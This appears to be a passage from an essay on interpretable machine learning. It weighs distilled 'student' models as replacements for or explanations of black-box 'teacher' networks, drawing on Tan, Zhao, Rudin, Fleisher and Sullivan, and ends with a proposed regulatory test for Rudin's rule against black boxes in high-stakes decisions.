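Tan and colleagues trained a large and a small network to predict the values of a known formula, the sum of eight separate curves. The large network's typical error was 0.14 and the small one's was 0.48. An additive student of the large network closely reproduced the true curves. A student of the small network reproduced only their rough outlines, which makes it a poor replacement but a good explanation, because the small network had learned only those outlines. The researchers also tested the large network on inputs where its student's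 curves departed from the formula, and it was less accurate there, with an error of 0.17.

Correcting a student so that it can replace a network can make it a worse explanation of that network. Tan and colleagues also distilled a network trained on credit data from a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO. The organisers had listed 16 features that should each push the prediction in one direction only. The student's curves behaved as expected for 15 of them, but the curve for the time since a person last opened a credit account rose where it should have fallen. When the researchers varied this feature in the network itself, the prediction rose in 70% of cases, so the student's curve reflected a real problem in the network. A lender about to deploy the student could force that curve to fall, but the corrected student would no longer describe the network, which would still have the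 problem.

Some students must meet both standards because their makers want to deploy them and also present them as explanations of the teacher's predictions. Zhao and colleagues come close to this in their study of the Michigan transit service. They treat a student as an account of the teacher's "internal prediction mechanism" and suggest that the most accurate students could replace the teacher. To trust a student, they require that the teacher be accurate and that the student be both faithful to it and accurate on separate test data.

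These conditions for the double role are sensible, but one of the two candidates for replacement does not clearly meet them. The student for people who currently cycle was 89.7% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the teacher, but it explained only 49% of the variance in the teacher's scores. A planner could reasonably use it for forecasts but should be wary of using it to describe the teacher. The student for the second-highest income level was a better candidate. It was 88.2% accurate, compared with 89.7% for the teacher, and had an R² of 0.80.

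Zhao and colleagues also treat the students as evidence of how travellers with different incomes make decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world. A claim about travellers depends on both, so it can be wrong even if the student copies the teacher perfectly.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that post hoc explanation fails whether or not the student is completely faithful to the black box. If a readable student is completely faithful, the owner can use it instead of the black box. If it isn't, it misrepresents the black box on some inputs, and people who cannot tell which ones cannot rely on any of its explanations. An imperfect student also makes faults harder to trace, because an analyst has to check two models instead of one.

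The first half of this argument requires less than complete faithfulness, because a student can replace a black box if it matches the outputs, however it computes them. The second half probably understates the problem. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and also wherever the models make the same decision for different reasons. The lender could run both models on each applicant and withhold the explanation when their decisions differ, but the applicant sees only the explanation and cannot check whether they agree.

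The share of cases on which two models disagree must be at least as large as the difference between their accuracies. Zhao and colleagues' main student was 13.3 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, so the two disagreed about at least 13.3% of people. A student that is much less accurate than its teacher is therefore a poor explanation of it as well as a poor replacement. If the student is just as accurate, it may as well replace the teacher. Using a student as an explanation is easiest to defend when the accuracy gap is small but still large enough to matter. For example, if a bank makes a million decisions a year and its network is one percentage point more accurate than the student, the network gets 10,000 more of them right. The bank then has a reason to keep the network, and the two models could still agree on as many as 99% of cases.

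### The reply from idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers that an explanation can be false in places and still give real understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as if they never interacted, which is false of every real gas, yet people who learn it understand gases better. Similarly, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food.

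Fleisher accepts that an explanatory model computes something different from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it, but denies that this rules out significant understanding. False assumptions can make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some features as unimportant, or suppress real influences so that others stand out. According to Fleisher, LIME does all of this when it fits a weighted sum to small changes around one case. Fleisher concedes that a perfect readable copy would make the black box unnecessary, and leaves open whether successful explanations are currently rare.

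Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already compared explanations with scientific models and reached a much more cautious conclusion. An approximation helps experts who know where it fails. Engineers can use Newtonian physics for most purposes, but GPS satellites need corrections from general relativity. An approximation may mislead someone who doesn't know its limits, and Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that researchers seldom tested or documented those limits. Documentation for the lender's additive student would have to state that the student overstates the effect of debt at high incomes and understates it at low ones.

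Sullivan separates good idealisations from bad ones by whether what they distort makes a difference to the result. The gas law is a good idealisation at low pressure and high temperature, where the things it distorts make almost no difference. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a bad one in a model where nitrogen pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms travelled much further. Modellers later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms.

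One of Sullivan's tests applies this idea to explanations. If an explanation treats a feature as irrelevant, removing the feature should leave the black box's decision unchanged. Suppose the lender explains its network with the two-leaf tree that approves high incomes and refuses low ones. The network approves high-income applicants whatever their debt, so ignoring debt is a harmless simplification for them. The network and the tree also agree in refusing an applicant with low income and high debt, which a fidelity score would count as a success. But the network would have approved the same person with low debt, so the tree leaves out debt, the one thing the applicant might be able to change.

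The result depends on what "removing" a feature means. If the lender instead averaged over both levels of debt, this applicant's probability would be 0.30. The lender would still refuse the applicant, and the test would not detect the problem. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test, although the erasure tests used in language processing come close. From other evidence, such as successful attempts to manipulate LIME and SHAP, Sullivan concluded that both methods probably distort things that matter.

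Páez points out that a simple scientific model describes the same part of the world as a detailed one, while a surrogate describes another model. This should make surrogates easier to check, because researchers with access to the black box can run it as often as they like.

Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that an imperfect explanation cannot help anyone. It is useful for a developer to learn from LIME that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, even if LIME's weights are slightly off. The reply is less help to someone refused a loan, who needs the explanation to be right about that particular decision. The comparison with physics also fails on the point that matters most to Rudin, because a lender can replace its network with a student, whereas nobody can replace a gas with the gas law. An idealised explanation is therefore easiest to justify where nobody has a readable model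 that performs the task well enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes its examples from science, where opaque models predict protein structures with unprecedented accuracy.

### When the teacher is simple but secret

Rudin assumes that whoever has a faithful student can also stop using the black box. When the model is secret, the person with the student often lacks that power. If its documentation is right, COMPAS is a weighted sum, and an additive student with the right inputs might copy it exactly. A defendant's lawyer with such a copy could not make the court give up COMPAS. But the lawyer could show how many points the defendant had received for age, so the copy would be valuable as an explanation. *Distill-and-Compare* did something like this for the New York police score, using a mimic model that recovered the score's three weights.

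The lawyer would need more than matching scores, since a formula with a spurious term for group membership can also match a secret score perfectly. Even an exact copy would not show that readable models can rival complicated ones, because the teacher was already readable. The copy would only reveal the secret formula, which the owner could do more reliably by publishing it. Rudin could fairly reply that the court could switch to a published model. That would help future defendants, but people COMPAS has already scored would still need an explanation of their scores.

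### What distillation shows about each approach

When a student matches its teacher's accuracy, supporters of intrinsic interpretability can say that an accurate readable model was possible all along and that the teacher was only a training aid. The student proves this by existing, however its makers found it. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful during development, for instance to establish what level of accuracy is possible. She also argues that if a black box can exploit a hidden pattern in the data, a readable model might be able to find the same pattern. Tan and colleagues compared additive students with their teacher networks on five datasets:

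| Data | Measure | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Ranking score (higher is better) | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| FICO credit data | Ranking score | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Magic (a physics dataset) | Ranking score | 94.1 | 90.8 |
| Bicycle rentals | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Online loans | Typical error | 1.91 | 2.35 |

(The ranking score is the chance, out of 100, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

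The first two rows favour the intrinsic side. Defenders of post hoc explanation can point to the other three, where the student is clearly worse and a user might well want to keep the network. They can add that even a successful student needed a black box to train it, and that distilled trees are usually more accurate than trees that ordinary algorithms learn directly from the data.

Both of these points are weaker than they look. The additive students had no interaction terms, so the gaps in the table reflect the limits of that form, not of all readable models. The figures also leave out additive models trained directly on the outcomes, so they cannot show whether the students needed a teacher. Researchers who make that comparison with trees usually train the direct tree with an algorithm that adds one condition at a time.

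A better algorithm can make a tree more accurate without a teacher. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare two algorithms on a standard test problem. The older one, CART, produced a tree with 16 leaves that was 69.4% accurate on new cases. GOSDT, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, produced a tree with nine leaves that was 73.2% accurate. That is a gain of almost four points, whereas the student in Zhao and colleagues' study was only about one point more accurate than a tree trained directly on the same amount of data. The two datasets are very different, but some of the benefit of distillation may come from making up for a weak algorithm.

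Rudin, Chen and colleagues also explain why a student's failure is weak evidence against readable models in general. A student has to imitate one black box, and a simple imitation of a complicated function usually loses accuracy. Someone who trains a model directly on the data can choose any model in the Rashomon set. So a readable model as accurate as the teacher may exist even if no readable student can copy that teacher.

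Neither side gains much from a readable student if the teacher was wrong. The student trained on the FICO data inherited the network's rising curve. The curve shows what the network learned but not why. The cause could be a quirk of the data, a correlation with another feature, or chance during training. Distilling a network at successive stages of training can give a partial view of how it learned. Tan and colleagues did this with a network trained on medical data. They expected overfitting to make the curves bumpier, but found that much of the problem came from predictions becoming too extreme. This describes what changed during training, but finding the cause would still take experiments on the training itself.

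A fair test of the two approaches compares three models on the same new cases: the black box, its student, and a model of the same readable form as the student, trained directly on the outcomes with a good algorithm.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| All three are equally accurate. | Intrinsic interpretability. The black box was unnecessary even for training. |
| The student matches the black box, but the directly trained model does not. | A readable model for decisions, with a black box to help train it. |
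| The black box beats the others, whichever readable form researchers try. | Keeping the black box and explaining it post hoc, if the extra accuracy matters. |

Zhao and colleagues' student for the second-highest income level was 16 points more accurate than the directly trained tree, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tree covered people of every income, not just that group.

The last result in the table would show that people need post hoc explanations, but not that the explanations work. To show that they work, a student used as an explanation would have to predict correctly how the black box's output changes when an input changes, for refusals and small groups as well as on average. A student that is much less accurate than the black box is a poor candidate, because the share of cases on which the two disagree must be at least as large as the gap in accuracy.

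### Testing Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The company would be responsible for making sure that no such model existed, and selling a black box when one did could count as false advertising. Rudin thinks the milder reporting rule might have a similar effect, because companies would have to try interpretable methods and would risk criticism if they did so carelessly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues make no such demand for low-stakes decisions such as advertising.

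Distillation suits this rule because one good student is enough to prove that a readable model exists. A regulator could ask an independent laboratory to distil a black box into several readable forms, train models of the same forms directly on the data, and test all the models on cases none had seen. Tan and colleagues' networks for pneumonia and credit would fail this test because additive students matched them. Their network for online loans would pass the first round, and the laboratory would next try a student with interaction terms.

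A failed search proves much less, since someone may find a better readable model a year later. Any approval should therefore be open to challenge. The laboratory should be independent, because a company that wants to keep its black box has a reason to search badly, for example by trying only old algorithms. It would need permission to query the model, and preferably access to the model's probabilities as well as its decisions.

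The regulator would also have to define "the same level of performance". If two models disagree on 10% of yes-or-no decisions, it takes about 3,800 test cases to measure the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Models with equal accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. The lender's network and its additive student are wrong about roughly the same number of old loans, but 80 of the network's 90 mistakes were approving borrowers who defaulted, while 60 of the student's were refusing borrowers who repaid. The lender and its applicants would probably disagree about which model is better, so the regulator should choose its measure before the test. For this lender the choice would make no difference, because the four-leaf tree gives exactly the same probabilities as the network. Under Rudin's rule, the lender would have to use the tree.
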